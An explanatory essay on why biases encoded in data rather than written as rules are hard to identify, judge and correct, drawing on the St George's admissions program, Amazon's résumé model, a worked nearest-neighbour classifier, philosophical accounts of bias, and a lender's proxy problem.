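# Why biases that are encoded but never written down are hard to find, judge and correct

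## Two screening programs, one with a bias that could be read

A bias is a systematic tendency to reach some conclusions rather than others. It need not be wrongful; few people object to a spam filter's bias against messages that announce a lottery win. Whether a bias is wrongful becomes a pressing question when the conclusions are about people and differ by race, sex, age or religion. These are examples of sensitive attributes, which are characteristics that law or morality restricts as grounds for a decision.

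A represented bias is expressed in a rule or belief. For example, a program may contain a rule that deducts points from an applicant for a foreign name, or a manager may believe, and say if asked, that women make poor engineers. An encoded bias arises from the way ordinary data and ordinary processing combine, without any single rule or belief that expresses it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), calls encoded biases "truly implicit" and argues that people can have them as well as machines. She holds that they make bias harder to identify, evaluate and mitigate.

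Two programs for sorting applicants, built about 35 years apart, illustrate the distinction. A London medical school used a program whose bias anyone with access could have read. Amazon's engineers found a readable bias in theirs, deleted it, and could not tell how much bias remained.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about twelve applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). The school therefore rejected most applicants on paper, without meeting them. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and himself an assessor, began writing a program in the 1970s to take over this first sift. His main motive was efficiency,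 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He also hoped that a single procedure would remove the inconsistencies in how his colleagues handled the forms.

Franglen studied how the assessors made their choices, wrote a program to mimic them, and modified it until, in 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes the figure as how often the program and panel agreed, which is a different measure. Also in 1979, the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

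Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples, has names for the parts of this procedure. A feature is a piece of information about each case, such as an exam grade or a place of birth. The label is the outcome the program has to predict, which at St George's was the panel's grading. Training means adjusting the program on past cases until its outputs come close to the labels. Franglen did by hand much of what a computer now does automatically with far more features and cases, but the logic and its weakness are the same. The panel's gradings served as the standard of correctness, so if the panel marked women down, a program that also marked them down would match the standard better than one that did not. The high correlation that persuaded the school to adopt the program therefore measured how closely it copied the staff, including their prejudice.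 Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and reflected one already in the system. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst (2014) argue more generally in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers through imperfect data.

The national application form had no question about race. The school classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth, and the program used this classification, along with sex, in its score. Lowry and Macpherson report that women and members of racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview "independent of academic considerations". They give no point values, but IEEE Spectrum reports that an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three points on average.

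A chance observation supports these figures. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had written to the dean four times to ask how it selected students, and had received one reply, which did not address his concerns. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that in November 1986 he walked past an open office door and saw an administrator, William Evans, entering applications, including each applicant's sex and ethnicity, into a computer. Collier asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When Evans, at Collier's request, changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the first candidate would get an interview and the second would be rejected.

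The gap of 18 equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum gives, 15 and three. In that article the program subtracts points from a score, while Collier's account implies that it added them, but the effect on the applicant is the same. The exact match may be partly luck, because the figure for women is an average. Collier had also changed two attributes at once, so his comparison could not show how much each contributed to the gap. Evans told him that the weighting against non-Caucasians was much heavier than the one against women, which fits the published values.

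Nothing in the program's construction concealed its bias, but accounts of who had read the program conflict. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review some years later, after staff had become worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. The reviewers noticed the rules on names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The journalist Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point at its reviews. Evans had objected in 1984, and his line manager had told him to keep the matter confidential. The official inquiry criticised staff because many did not know what the program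 contained and those who did failed to report it.

The make-up of the student body was misleadingly reassuring. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had names that sounded non-European, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that a school could reject minority applicants unfairly and still enrol many of them, because some got the exam grades and came in through clearing, the late round in which British institutions fill their remaining places. Of those who gained entry, 37 per cent of non-Caucasians came through clearing, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasians. Enrolment figures combined clearing with ordinary admissions. To detect bias at the first sift, the school would have had to compare the share of each racial group that it invited to interview, but the application form did not record race.

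Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, who had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of discriminatory selection, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with enforcement powers under the Race Relations Act 1976. In February 1988, the Commission published its finding that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. If those 60 had done as well at interview as the other interviewees, about 40 would have received an offer.

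The bias was easy to judge, because British law already forbade less favourable treatment on racial grounds and the program expressed such treatment as a number. Lowry and Macpherson considered two possible defences, neither of which would have justified the deductions. Some doctors trained overseas had poor English, but everyone who applied through the national form would have had a good command of it. Women might want time off for their families, but the health service could provide crèches, and it could not do without women when they made up nearly half of medical school entrants.

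IEEE Spectrum goes further and argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that the Commission caught St George's only because the school had put its own into a program. The claim about how St George's was caught seems right, whether or not discrimination was rampant elsewhere. The panel's gradings must have had much the same bias before 1979, since Franglen copied it from them. Collier attributes it to racism and sexism among many of the staff. The surviving accounts do not show whether individual assessors held beliefs they would have admitted to or graded out of habit without any such belief. Franglen's analysis put the bias into a form that an investigator could read on a screen.

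The correction was also direct. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures. The Commission chose not to serve the formal notice the law allowed. It recommended that staff learn what any selection program contains, that no one person have sole charge of any stage, and that the national form ask about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them, but without the question nobody could compare acceptance rates between racial groups. The admissions services began to monitor home applicants by race in 1990.

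Scrapping the program removed the rule but could not remove the habits of the people whose judgments had supplied the labels, and there is evidence that such habits persisted in the profession. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to the 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom. After allowing for qualifications, they found that an applicant's surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, as one would expect if selectors were reacting to the names on the forms.

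### Amazon's résumé model

Amazon's program never had a field for sex, as far as anyone has reported. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. In 2014 the company set up a team in Edinburgh to automate the search for promising job candidates. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés came from ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

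By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not rate candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most computing applicants shared, such as writing particular programming languages. It favoured applicants who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

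Dastin attributes the bias to the predominance of men in the training material. That explanation is incomplete, as the biostatistician Lumley (2018) showed in *Carefully taught*, published the day after the story appeared. It is a dialogue about a sexist selection program that seems to be Amazon's until the last line reveals that it is St George's. Lumley argues that a program trained on which applications people accepted should be estimating the probability of acceptance, which the number of applicants of each sex does not affect. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and a company accepts 10 per cent of each. The successful group then contains 90 men and 10 women, but a woman's chance equals a man's, so predicting acceptance gives no reason to mark down the word "women's". If the company accepts only 5 per cent of equally good women, its past decisions create a reason to mark the word down.

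Under a different design, the small number of women would be enough to cause the bias. If engineers train a model only on the résumés of successful candidates and have it score new applicants by resemblance, words typical of women will lower a résumé's score simply because few of the training résumés came from women. Dastin does not report what label Amazon used, so the cause remains open, and the remedy depends on it. Better labels would address biased past choices, but if the model scored resemblance, engineers would have to give it a different task.

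Amazon's engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms they had found. According to Dastin's sources, this gave no guarantee that the models would not find other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. A simplified version of the arithmetic makes their worry concrete. (The report does not describe the real models at this level of detail.) Suppose that each term has a weight and that a résumé's score is the sum of the weights of the terms in it. Let *w* be a term's weight, *m* the share of men's résumés that contain it and *f* the share of women's. The average gap between men's scores and women's is then

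gap = *w*₁(*m*₁ − *f*₁) + *w*₂(*m*₂ − *f*₂) + … , with one product for each term.

Setting the weight of "women's" to zero removes only one of the 50,000 products in the sum. If a hundred verbs each add a fiftieth of a star, and each appears on 30 per cent of men's résumés and 10 per cent of women's, together they put the average man 0.4 stars ahead, though no single verb's weight would look suspicious. The program contains the weights but not the frequencies *m* and *f*, which depend on how men and women write résumés. Without those frequencies, a reader can't tell whether the weight on "executed" favours either sex.

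Retraining without the obvious words can make matters worse. If the labels are still biased, training will tend to put more weight on other features that separate the groups, which are proxies for sex. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Barocas and Selbst observe that in some contexts nobody will be able to separate the legitimate criteria from the forbidden ones, because both carry the same information.

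Amazon never publicly tested the edited models. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Bias was only one of the reasons. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources described the results as almost random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case shows that the developers could not guarantee the models were unbiased, even after deleting every offending term they knew of. It does not establish that the edited models were still biased.

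The penalty on "women's" was a represented bias, because it was a readable response to a word that refers to sex. Any advantage men gained from the verbs was encoded. At St George's, the score itself included a term for race. The program therefore fits awkwardly in the list of machine biases that opens Johnson's case, because although it copied human prejudice, as her other examples seem to do, it did so in a written rule.

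### Three tasks and three ways of looking

Identifying a bias means showing that the tendency exists and, ideally, what produces it. Investigators can do this in three broad ways, each with its own requirements.

Inspection means reading a program's rules, weights and inputs, or the beliefs and reasons that a person states. It requires access and a bias that is in readable form. St George's met both conditions for four years, which shows that inspection can still fail if nobody is willing to do it. At Amazon, people were willing to inspect the program and found two kinds of offending term. The verbs were just as visible, but someone had to know which sex used them more to recognise them as a problem.

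An outcome test compares results or error rates across groups. It requires knowing which group each person belongs to and comparing, at the right stage, people who are alike in the respects that ought to count. Enrolment figures at St George's did not meet the second requirement, and the missing question on the form ruled out anything better. An advantage of the test is that it works without any knowledge of the mechanism. Lumley argues that, however the bias came in, the people responsible at the school should have known it was possible and audited the results.

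A paired test changes one cue in an otherwise identical case and compares the two decisions. It requires a decision-maker that will judge the same case twice and a cue that the tester can change by itself. Collier's experiment was nearly a strict paired test, and it took only a few minutes because the program had a field for each attribute. A tester at Amazon could have added or removed the word "women's" and compared the star ratings. But the tester would have had to guess which other words to swap, and a woman's résumé differs from a man's in more than one word.

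Evaluating a bias means deciding whether it is wrongful, unlawful or simply mistaken. The Commission could point to a deduction for race and ask what justified it. A preference for "executed" is harder to condemn, because the word's weight alone does not show whether the preference reflects a real difference in what candidates had done or a difference in how men and women describe the same work.

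Mitigating a bias means reducing it or its effects. St George's could have done this by deleting a rule, but it scrapped the whole program. Amazon's engineers deleted the words they had found, and after that nothing else written down clearly needed to be deleted.

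## A simple classifier that acts on a stereotype it does not contain

Amazon's models had 50,000 terms, too many for anyone to trace how each word affected the star rating. To argue that encoded bias exists, Johnson uses a program small enough to work through by hand. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar cases on record. In Johnson's opening example, it tells skis from snowboards. The records give the length, width and correct label of some objects. For a new object, the program finds the five recorded objects closest in length and width and assigns the label that most of them have.

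Johnson then uses the same program to predict from a person's age whether that person is good or bad with computers.

### Twelve records and a newcomer

Suppose the records cover twelve people of these ages:

- good with computers: 19, 23, 27, 31, 38, 66
- bad with computers: 45, 61, 68, 71, 74, 80

Training here consists only of storing the records. When a newcomer aged 70 arrives, the program calculates the age difference |*a* − 70| for every stored age *a*. The five people closest in age are 71 (one year away), 68 (two), 66 and 74 (four each) and 61 (nine). Four of these five are bad with computers, so the program labels the newcomer bad with computers.

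The program needs only four instructions: subtract the ages, sort by distance, take the first five, and count the labels. None of them refers to old people. The same instructions would classify skis if the records held measurements of skis, and they would label a 25-year-old bad with computers if the two lists of ages were swapped. The records do not contain the stereotype either. Each gives one person's age and ability, and the 66-year-old is a counterexample to the stereotype.

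Yet the program behaves as if it had a rule about age. Repeating the calculation for every age shows that it labels everyone aged 49 or under good and everyone aged 50 or over bad. A programmer could get the same results with a single line that answers "bad" if the age is 50 or more. That line would be a represented bias, whereas the bias in the nearest-neighbour program is encoded, because it arises from how the records are spread and how the program compares them.

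No single record contains the bias. If an editor deletes any one of the six "bad" records, the vote on the 70-year-old is still four to one, because the 80-year-old replaces any deleted neighbour. The editor would have to delete four of the six to change the result.

Adding records works better. Suppose we add three people aged 69, 70 and 72, all of whom are good with computers. The newcomer's five nearest neighbours are now aged 70, 69, 71, 72 and 68, and they vote three to two for "good", even though nobody has changed the classifier's instructions. In Johnson's model, encoded bias can in principle be mitigated this way, by adding counter-stereotypical examples that weaken the link between the feature and the label until the feature is no longer a useful guide.

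The improvement is local, however, as the results for other ages show.

| Newcomer's age | Label from the original twelve records | Label after adding 69, 70 and 72 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 49 | good | good |
| 50 to 57 | bad | bad |
| 58 to 74 | bad | good |
| 75 and over | bad | bad |

People close in age to the three new examples benefit, while a 55-year-old and a 76-year-old get the same label as before. Testing only a 70-year-old would suggest that the bias was gone.

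It may also be hard to find the examples. Johnson imagines a similar classifier that judges who is presidential by comparing people with past candidates. More women and people of colour among those candidates would weaken its bias, but there have been few, probably because of such bias. If the existing pattern is real, making the program ignore it may also make it less accurate.

Whether better data would help depends on how the records became skewed, and Johnson describes three ways this can happen. A programmer might collect the data at a library on a day when high-school students are teaching social media to residents of an assisted living facility, so the sample contains unusually skilled young people and unusually unskilled old ones. The labels might be prejudiced, as they were at St George's. Or the sample might be fair and the labels correct, because older people in that society really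 are worse with computers on average, perhaps as a result of discrimination. All three could produce the same twelve records and the same output. Better sampling would fix the first problem and careful labelling the second, but neither would change accurate records of an unequal society. Johnson thinks many real cases of algorithmic bias arise in the third way.

### From the program to people

Johnson then argues that a mind could work in the same way. An academic helps an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. Asked why, he says that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. His general belief plays the same role as the single line of code. Another academic gives Jan the same help but cannot say why, and she says she believes elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. She has gone from "Jan is elderly" to "Jan is bad with computers" without any general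 premise she would accept.

Johnson argues that her behaviour can be explained without supposing that she holds the premise unconsciously. She may instead remember many people she has met and judge a new acquaintance by the ones who seem most similar. She would then need only memories of particular people, and no belief, conscious or unconscious, about elderly people in general. The classifier shows that a system can draw such conclusions systematically without storing the generalisation. An observer who knows only what she did and what she denies therefore cannot infer that she has a hidden belief.

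*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares three evaluators who each reject Mary's application to a graduate programme in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles, but Mary just seems less suitable to her, for reasons she does not articulate and could not defend. MatGPT is a program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics. All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

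Johnson explains what the three have in common with a functional account, which defines bias by what it does. Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination, and a bias is whatever systematically resolves this in favour of some conclusions over others. Johnson's standard example comes from vision. A shaded disc on a page could be a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below or a flat patch of grey. People usually see a bump or a hollow, depending on the shading, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea animal that lived above glowing cracks in the ocean floor.

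The twelve records also don't settle the question, because they contain no information about a 70-year-old who is not among them. The program settles it by assuming that people close in age have similar skills. Without some assumption of this kind, it could not predict anything about a new case. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point about learning algorithms in 1980. On the functional account, therefore, bias is not a fault in itself, and Johnson needs separate grounds for objecting to what happened to Mary.

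It also allows very different mechanisms to count as the same bias. Johnson (2023), in *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, separates the input (Jan is elderly) and the output (Jan is bad with computers) from the "bias-construct", which is whatever leads from one to the other. The construct is a belief for Mr. T, and Johnson suggests that it is an automatic association for Ms. O and a similarity calculation for MatGPT. Philosophers of mind call a function multiply realizable if different mechanisms can perform it. The one-line rule and the nearest-neighbour program give the same output for every age and are two realizations of one bias.

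### Why asking and deleting can both fail

An investigator could easily find a bias like Mr. T's by asking him about it, but Johnson describes two ways in which a person can be unaware of a bias. The mind may store a generalisation "below" consciousness, where introspection cannot reach it, as in many theories of implicit bias. Or the bias may emerge "above" the individual conscious states, as a pattern among them. Johnson's example is a chess player who thinks about every move but has never noticed a habit of bringing the queen out early, and is surprised when an opponent complains about it.

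Better questioning or more honest introspection might reveal a buried belief. Neither would reveal the chess player's habit as directly, because the player has no stored thought about it to report. The player could learn of it only as the opponent did, by looking at a series of games. Methods that compare decisions are therefore better suited to finding encoded bias. Testing the original classifier this way takes only two runs that differ only in age, one at 30 and one at 70. The choice of ages matters, since comparing 60 with 70 would find nothing.

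An encoded bias can be easy to see. Anyone who listed the twelve records in order of age would notice the pattern at once. Johnson's claim that encoded bias is hard to identify depends partly on scale. Real programs may combine many features, and their internal categories are unlikely to match the ones people use when they state a stereotype. As in the chess example, the person concerned may also have no reason to look for the bias.

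Attempts to correct a bias can fail because the same bias may exist in more than one form. Suppose a program contains both the one-line rule and the nearest-neighbour procedure, and labels a person bad if either does. If an auditor deleted the rule, no labels would change, because the procedure would still label the same people bad.

Johnson argues in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024) that people can be in a similar position. Her example is the assumption that men are dangerous. In perception, this bias may be statistical, because past experience, including misleading images in the media, has linked men with danger. Someone with the bias may more readily see an ambiguous object as a weapon when a man is holding it. In thought, the same bias may rest on essentialism, the assumption that members of a category share a hidden inner nature that causes their outward traits.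 Johnson cites a 2009 experiment in which Taylor and colleagues told children aged five to ten about a baby boy raised on an island of women and girls, or a baby girl raised among men and boys. The children reliably used the baby's sex to predict its later behaviour, such as whether it would like to sew or to build things.

Johnson expects the two forms to respond to different treatment. Many examples of harmless men should weaken a statistical link but do less to essentialism, since a believer in a hidden nature can accept that it does not always show. Essentialism should respond better to reasoning, and Johnson points to research by Vasil and Lombrozo in which explanations based on people's position in society made essentialist ones less attractive. On perception, she reports that training has altered even adults' assumption that light comes from above and has reduced their difficulty in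 recognising faces of other races.

If the two forms respond differently, a treatment that removes one will leave the other, and the person may keep drawing the same conclusion. Johnson thinks this explains why no method has fully eliminated an individual's biases. That fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that the methods are weak. A better test would be to combine the two treatments and see whether together they eliminate a bias that neither eliminates alone.

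The mechanism also affects how we should judge a bias. The philosopher Louise Antony proposes that we judge a bias, as a route to knowledge, by whether the trait we start from is actually correlated with the trait we infer. If it is, the inference is acceptable, and any objection has to be to the injustice that produced the correlation. Johnson thinks this test is too lenient on essentialist biases. Someone who believes that women apologise often because of an inner female nature is reasoning from a false assumption, even if women do apologise often. The classifier contains no assumption about why age and skill are correlated, so that criticism doesn't apply to it. It can still be inaccurate or unfair to an individual 70-year-old.

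### Beliefs, associations and stored cases

Johnson opposes a view she calls representationalism, which holds that to have a bias is to have a mental state with the right content, such as a stereotype. A representationalist can accept everything about the classifier and still argue that human minds work differently. Ms. O, for example, may unconsciously believe that women are bad at mathematics.

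The classifier shows that a system can act on a stereotype without storing a generalisation, but people may still store one, and nothing in the story of Ms. O rules this out. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson says only that the colleague who denies the stereotype might be reasoning as the program does. She also acknowledges that most philosophers in the debate take implicit biases to be stored propositions. In *Biased by our Imaginings*, Sullivan-Bissett (2018) argues instead that they are unconscious imaginings.

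*The Psychology of Bias* (Johnson, 2019) identifies two facts that a theory of implicit bias has to explain. Implicit biases differ from the attitudes people report, and they respond to experience and evidence, sometimes rationally and sometimes not. The theory that these biases are unconscious beliefs easily explains the difference and the rational changes. It needs an addition, such as a barrier between the belief and the rest of the mind, to explain why someone can accept an argument against a stereotype and still act on the stereotype. The theory that people reason from remembered cases would explain this directly, because the argument would leave the memories unchanged. It would also explain why new experiences help. These two facts alone don't clearly favor either theory.

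Many psychologists explain implicit bias by association. In a model that Johnson takes from Gawronski and Bodenhausen, seeing Jan activates the concept "elderly", which activates others such as "wise", "frail" and "forgetful". The observer's immediate feeling about Jan depends on the balance of positive and negative concepts activated. Johnson points out that theorists do not usually take such a network to represent any relation between its concepts, so the model gives representationalism little support. If the model is correct, the dislike of Jan resembles the advantage that men may have gained from the verbs in Amazon's models, because each results from many small contributions, none of which represents the result.

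Another objection is that the classifier does contain representations, namely its twelve records. This is true and consistent with Johnson's account, in which the inputs and outputs of a social bias are representations and only the step between them may lack one. The dispute is over whether the records together represent the stereotype. If they do, then any accurate table of ages and skills represents every generalisation that someone could extract from it, and there is no longer a distinction between stating a rule and supplying the material for one. That distinction matters in practice because an editor can delete a stated rule, whereas deleting any one record from this program does not change how it classifies the 70-year-old.

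Dispositional accounts avoid the question of what is stored. The psychologist De Houwer, for example, holds that implicit bias is a pattern of behaviour. On his view, the two academics who help Jan have the same bias because they behave in the same way, and an investigator need not know what is in their heads. This suits outcome tests. Johnson objects that behaviour alone cannot show what a bias is about. She imagines a reader, Mark, who selects only philosophy papers by men. He might be choosing them by the author's sex, or he might never notice the names and choose papers with many citations, which in his field happen to be by men. Johnson hesitates to say that Mark is biased against women if he looks only at citations.

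Johnson's hesitation is hard to reconcile with *Algorithmic Bias*. There she describes a colleague who ignores Jan's age and judges her computer skills by her trust in Fox News, and says he has a bias that affects the elderly. Both men rely on a proxy, and neither thinks about the sensitive attribute behind it. A dispositional account would treat the two cases alike. To do the same, Johnson would have to decide how far a group must figure in the reasoning for a bias to count as a bias against that group.

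### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A biased judge departs from the norm of impartiality, and a biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin. Johnson calls this the norm-theoretic account. It explains why accusing someone of bias usually means accusing them of error, and why people who disagree about norms accuse each other of bias.

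The definition seems to cover too much. Johnson's counterexample is a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds a basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way against both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies to such cases that he is offering an explication, a more precise replacement for a loose everyday concept, which may differ from ordinary usage in borderline cases.

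Under Johnson's definition, an investigator can establish that the classifier is biased against people aged 50 and over before asking whether that bias is wrong. Under Kelly's, the investigator must identify a norm that the classifier breaks before calling it biased. If the classifier's records are accurate, it may not break any norm about following evidence. It may break a norm that people should be judged on their own abilities, but then it also breaks that norm for 30-year-olds.

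Kelly's reply to Johnson, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), argues that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as responses to underdetermination. An evaluator who disregards Mary's exceptional mathematics grades seems to be such a case, because the evaluator goes against evidence that favours Mary, and there is no obvious gap for a bias to fill. Johnson could answer that good grades never guarantee a successful career, so some gap remains. But almost every judgment leaves a gap of that sort, including that of an evaluator who gives the grades their proper weight. Kelly's account better explains what the evaluator who disregards Mary's grades did wrong, though underdetermination may explain why evaluators need assumptions at all.

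In the same exchange, Berker (2025) argues in *Comments on Kelly* against the non-pejorative sense of "bias" that Kelly allows, and his argument would also count against Johnson's broader use of the word. If Berker is right, Johnson needs another name for the general tendency. Her distinction between represented and encoded tendencies would still hold, because it applies to wrongful tendencies as well as harmless ones.

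A programmer might still object that Johnson has described biased data and not a biased algorithm, because the procedure only followed its records. The review of Kelly's book similarly defends people who follow misleading evidence. Those who believed long ago that the sun goes round the earth were wrong but not biased, because they were fitting their beliefs to the evidence.

The complaint is correct about the four instructions taken alone, but the results don't depend only on the records. If the program uses one neighbour instead of five, it labels a 65-year-old as good with computers, because the nearest record is the 66-year-old's. If it uses all twelve, every newcomer gets a six-to-six tie. The program's builder also chose age as the only feature, so all 70-year-olds get the same label whatever they can do. And if the records are an accurate sample of an unequal society, more careful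 data collection would reproduce the same pattern, so the remedy implied by the complaint is the wrong one.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations in a person

Being aware of a bias is a separate matter from whether the bias is a stored generalisation, and most of the evidence concerns awareness. In studies that Johnson reviews, people could predict fairly well how much bias they would show on a test of quick reactions. In some of these studies, the experimenters first showed participants examples and told them to attend to their gut feelings. A gut feeling about a face is the output of a bias. Someone can notice the feeling without knowing what produced it, just as a person can see a bump on the page without knowing that the visual system assumes light from above.

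Johnson therefore asks whether people could make the same predictions without seeing any examples. If they could not, they would seem to lack access to the mechanism and to be learning about it from its effects. She quotes a 2020 review by Hahn and Goedderz, which suggests that people are often unaware of these biases until a concrete stimulus triggers a feeling. This is evidence that the mechanism is unconscious, but it does not show whether it is a belief or a pattern among memories, because both would have the same effect.

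Johnson draws a different kind of evidence from cases of mistaken identity. If people show the bias towards someone they wrongly take for a member of the group, Johnson argues, the bias must involve a representation of the group, because the person does not belong to it. But if observers take a 50-year-old for 70 because of his grey hair, they may be reacting to the hair rather than to his supposed age. A false date of birth on a form would avoid that problem, but the test would still show only what the bias takes as input. The nearest-neighbour program would also react to a false age, even though it stores no generalisation.

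The way a bias changes should be more informative. The one-line rule and the nearest-neighbour program give identical answers until somebody intervenes. New records don't affect the rule, and they change the other program's answers only for some ages. An experimenter could look for a similar difference in people. If someone acts on an unconscious belief about the elderly and an argument changes that belief, her judgments of 55-year-olds and 76-year-olds should change together. Someone who relies on remembered cases should respond little to argument and more to new acquaintances, and her judgments should change most for people who resemble those acquaintances.

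The results would be hard to interpret. Beliefs also respond to examples, so a change after new encounters would not by itself rule out a belief. A response to argument would not prove that there was a belief, either. Johnson, for example, suggests that essentialism may be built into how the mind processes categories, without any stored statement about essences, but she still expects reasoning to weaken it. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, examines a related inference, from the success of certain interventions to the conclusion that implicit bias is neither associative nor unreflective. Byrd finds philosophical and empirical problems with this inference and concludes that implicit bias does seem to be associative, though not necessarily unreflective. Byrd argues that if some interventions do work by a non-associative route, both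 the received view and its main rival are false, and one alternative is that different kinds of process interact. This would fit Johnson's suggestion that one person can have the same bias in several forms.

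## A lender that is never told an applicant's race

Johnson's classifier sorted people by age because its records held nothing else about them. If they had held more, the obvious remedy would have been to delete the ages, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. It usually fails, as Amazon's engineers feared their edits would, because the remaining features contain much of the deleted information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a name on a résumé can reveal a person's sex, and so can the combination of pages in a browsing history.

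In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) adopts Johnson's distinction between two problems with such stand-ins, or proxies. The practical proxy problem is how to stop a program from relying on proxies. The hard proxy problem is how to explain what makes a feature a proxy, given that almost any feature correlates somewhat with race, sex or age.

### The same figures in two possible worlds

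Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two racial groups, A and B. It knows each applicant's district but not their group. In group A, 400 applicants live in North and 100 in South. In group B, 100 live in North and 400 in South. On past loans, 90 per cent of borrowers in North repaid and 70 per cent in South, so the lender approves everyone in North and rejects everyone in South. It therefore approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

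At least two different worlds would produce these figures. In what we can call the district world, repayment depends only on where people live, perhaps because North has steadier jobs. In the group world, it depends only on group, perhaps because employers everywhere pay members of B less, and North has the better record only because more members of A live there. If *a* and *b* are the two groups' repayment rates in the group world, then

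0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.9 in North, and

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.7 in South.

Adding the equations gives *a* + *b* = 1.6, and subtracting them gives *a* − *b* = 1/3. So about 96.7 per cent of A and 63.3 per cent of B repay.

| Repayment rate | A in North (400) | B in North (100) | A in South (100) | B in South (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District world | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Group world | 96.7% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 63.3% |

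In either world, 450 of the 500 applicants in North would repay and 350 of the 500 in South. More records of the same kind would only make the lender surer of those two repayment rates. If the files recorded each applicant's group, a clerk could tell the two worlds apart by looking at the 100 members of B in North. About 90 of them would repay in the district world and about 63 in the group world.

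Deleting group would also have different effects in the two worlds. Suppose the lender did record group and wanted the 500 safest borrowers. In the district world it would choose the applicants in North anyway, so deleting group would change nothing. In the group world it would approve all of A and none of B. Without group, it would use district instead and approve 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. That is better for B, but members of A would still be four times as likely to get a loan. The lender would also turn away 100 members of A in South who are as safe as any borrower it approves.

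*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) derives a similar limit in formal logic. It defines a proxy relative to a body of background knowledge and proves that if this knowledge never mentions the protected attribute, no feature counts as a proxy. Real lenders are often close to that position. Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders rarely observe race directly and usually estimate it, often from names and addresses. An estimate helps only if it uses more than the address. If our lender estimated race from district alone, it would give everyone in North the same 80 per cent chance of belonging to A, and could not tell whether the members of B among them repaid less often.

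### What a ban on district would do

Suppose a regulator forbids the lender to use district, but the files also contain nine minor facts about each applicant, such as their phone network and the hour at which they shop. On each fact, 65 per cent of people match the pattern typical of their own group. Within each group, the facts are unrelated to one another. Any one fact is a weak guide to an applicant's group, but a program that approved everyone with at least five facts typical of A would approve about 83 per cent of A and 17 per cent of B, a wider gap than the district rule produced.

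In the group world, 91 per cent of the people the program approved would repay, so the ban would not cost the lender money. The program would not need a concept of group to produce the ban. It only has to predict repayment, and each of the nine facts slightly predicts repayment because it is correlated with group.

The ban would do more harm in the district world, where the program would have been using a feature that did determine repayment. Without it, the nine facts would still be of some use, because they indicate group and group indicates district, but the program would in effect be judging people by group instead of by district. Approvals would again be 83 and 17 per cent, but only 84 per cent of approved borrowers would repay.

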